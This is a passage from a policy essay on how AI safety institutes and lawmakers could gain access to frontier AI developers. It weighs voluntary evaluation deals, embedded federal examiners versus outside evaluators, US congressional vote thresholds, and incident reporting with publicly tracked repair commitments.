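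There is some precedent for voluntary access. OpenAI has agreed to work with Poland's NASK research institute on evaluating advanced systems, and it has called for international standards that draw on the expertise of AI safety institutes (Reuters' *OpenAI and Poland NASK collaborate on AI safety research*). Institutes could respond by asking OpenAI to answer a common specification. They would not need a new organisation, because they could work through their existing network. ENSREG's reviewers similarly advised Europe to follow up the stress test through existing arrangements.

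Lawmakers can make access compulsory in several ways. Anthropic's bill relies on registered outside evaluators, who would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would place federal examiners inside companies, with full access to facilities and models. Permanent examiners could notice a problem before an accident, but they might grow too close to the company. Outside evaluators might be more independent but see less of the daily work.

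It is uncertain which of these powers the US Congress will create. Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), finds interest in AI legislation in both parties but expects divided government to complicate it. A bill needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and 67 Senate votes and 290 House votes to override a presidential veto. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees signs that mandatory incident reporting and kill switches might win such majorities.

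A duty to report incidents would be a useful start, because institutes cannot review incidents they never hear about, but it would not make developers carry out repairs. Until a government can order repairs, an institute could publish each repair a developer promises, with its deadline, and ask reviewers from another country to check whether the developer has made it.
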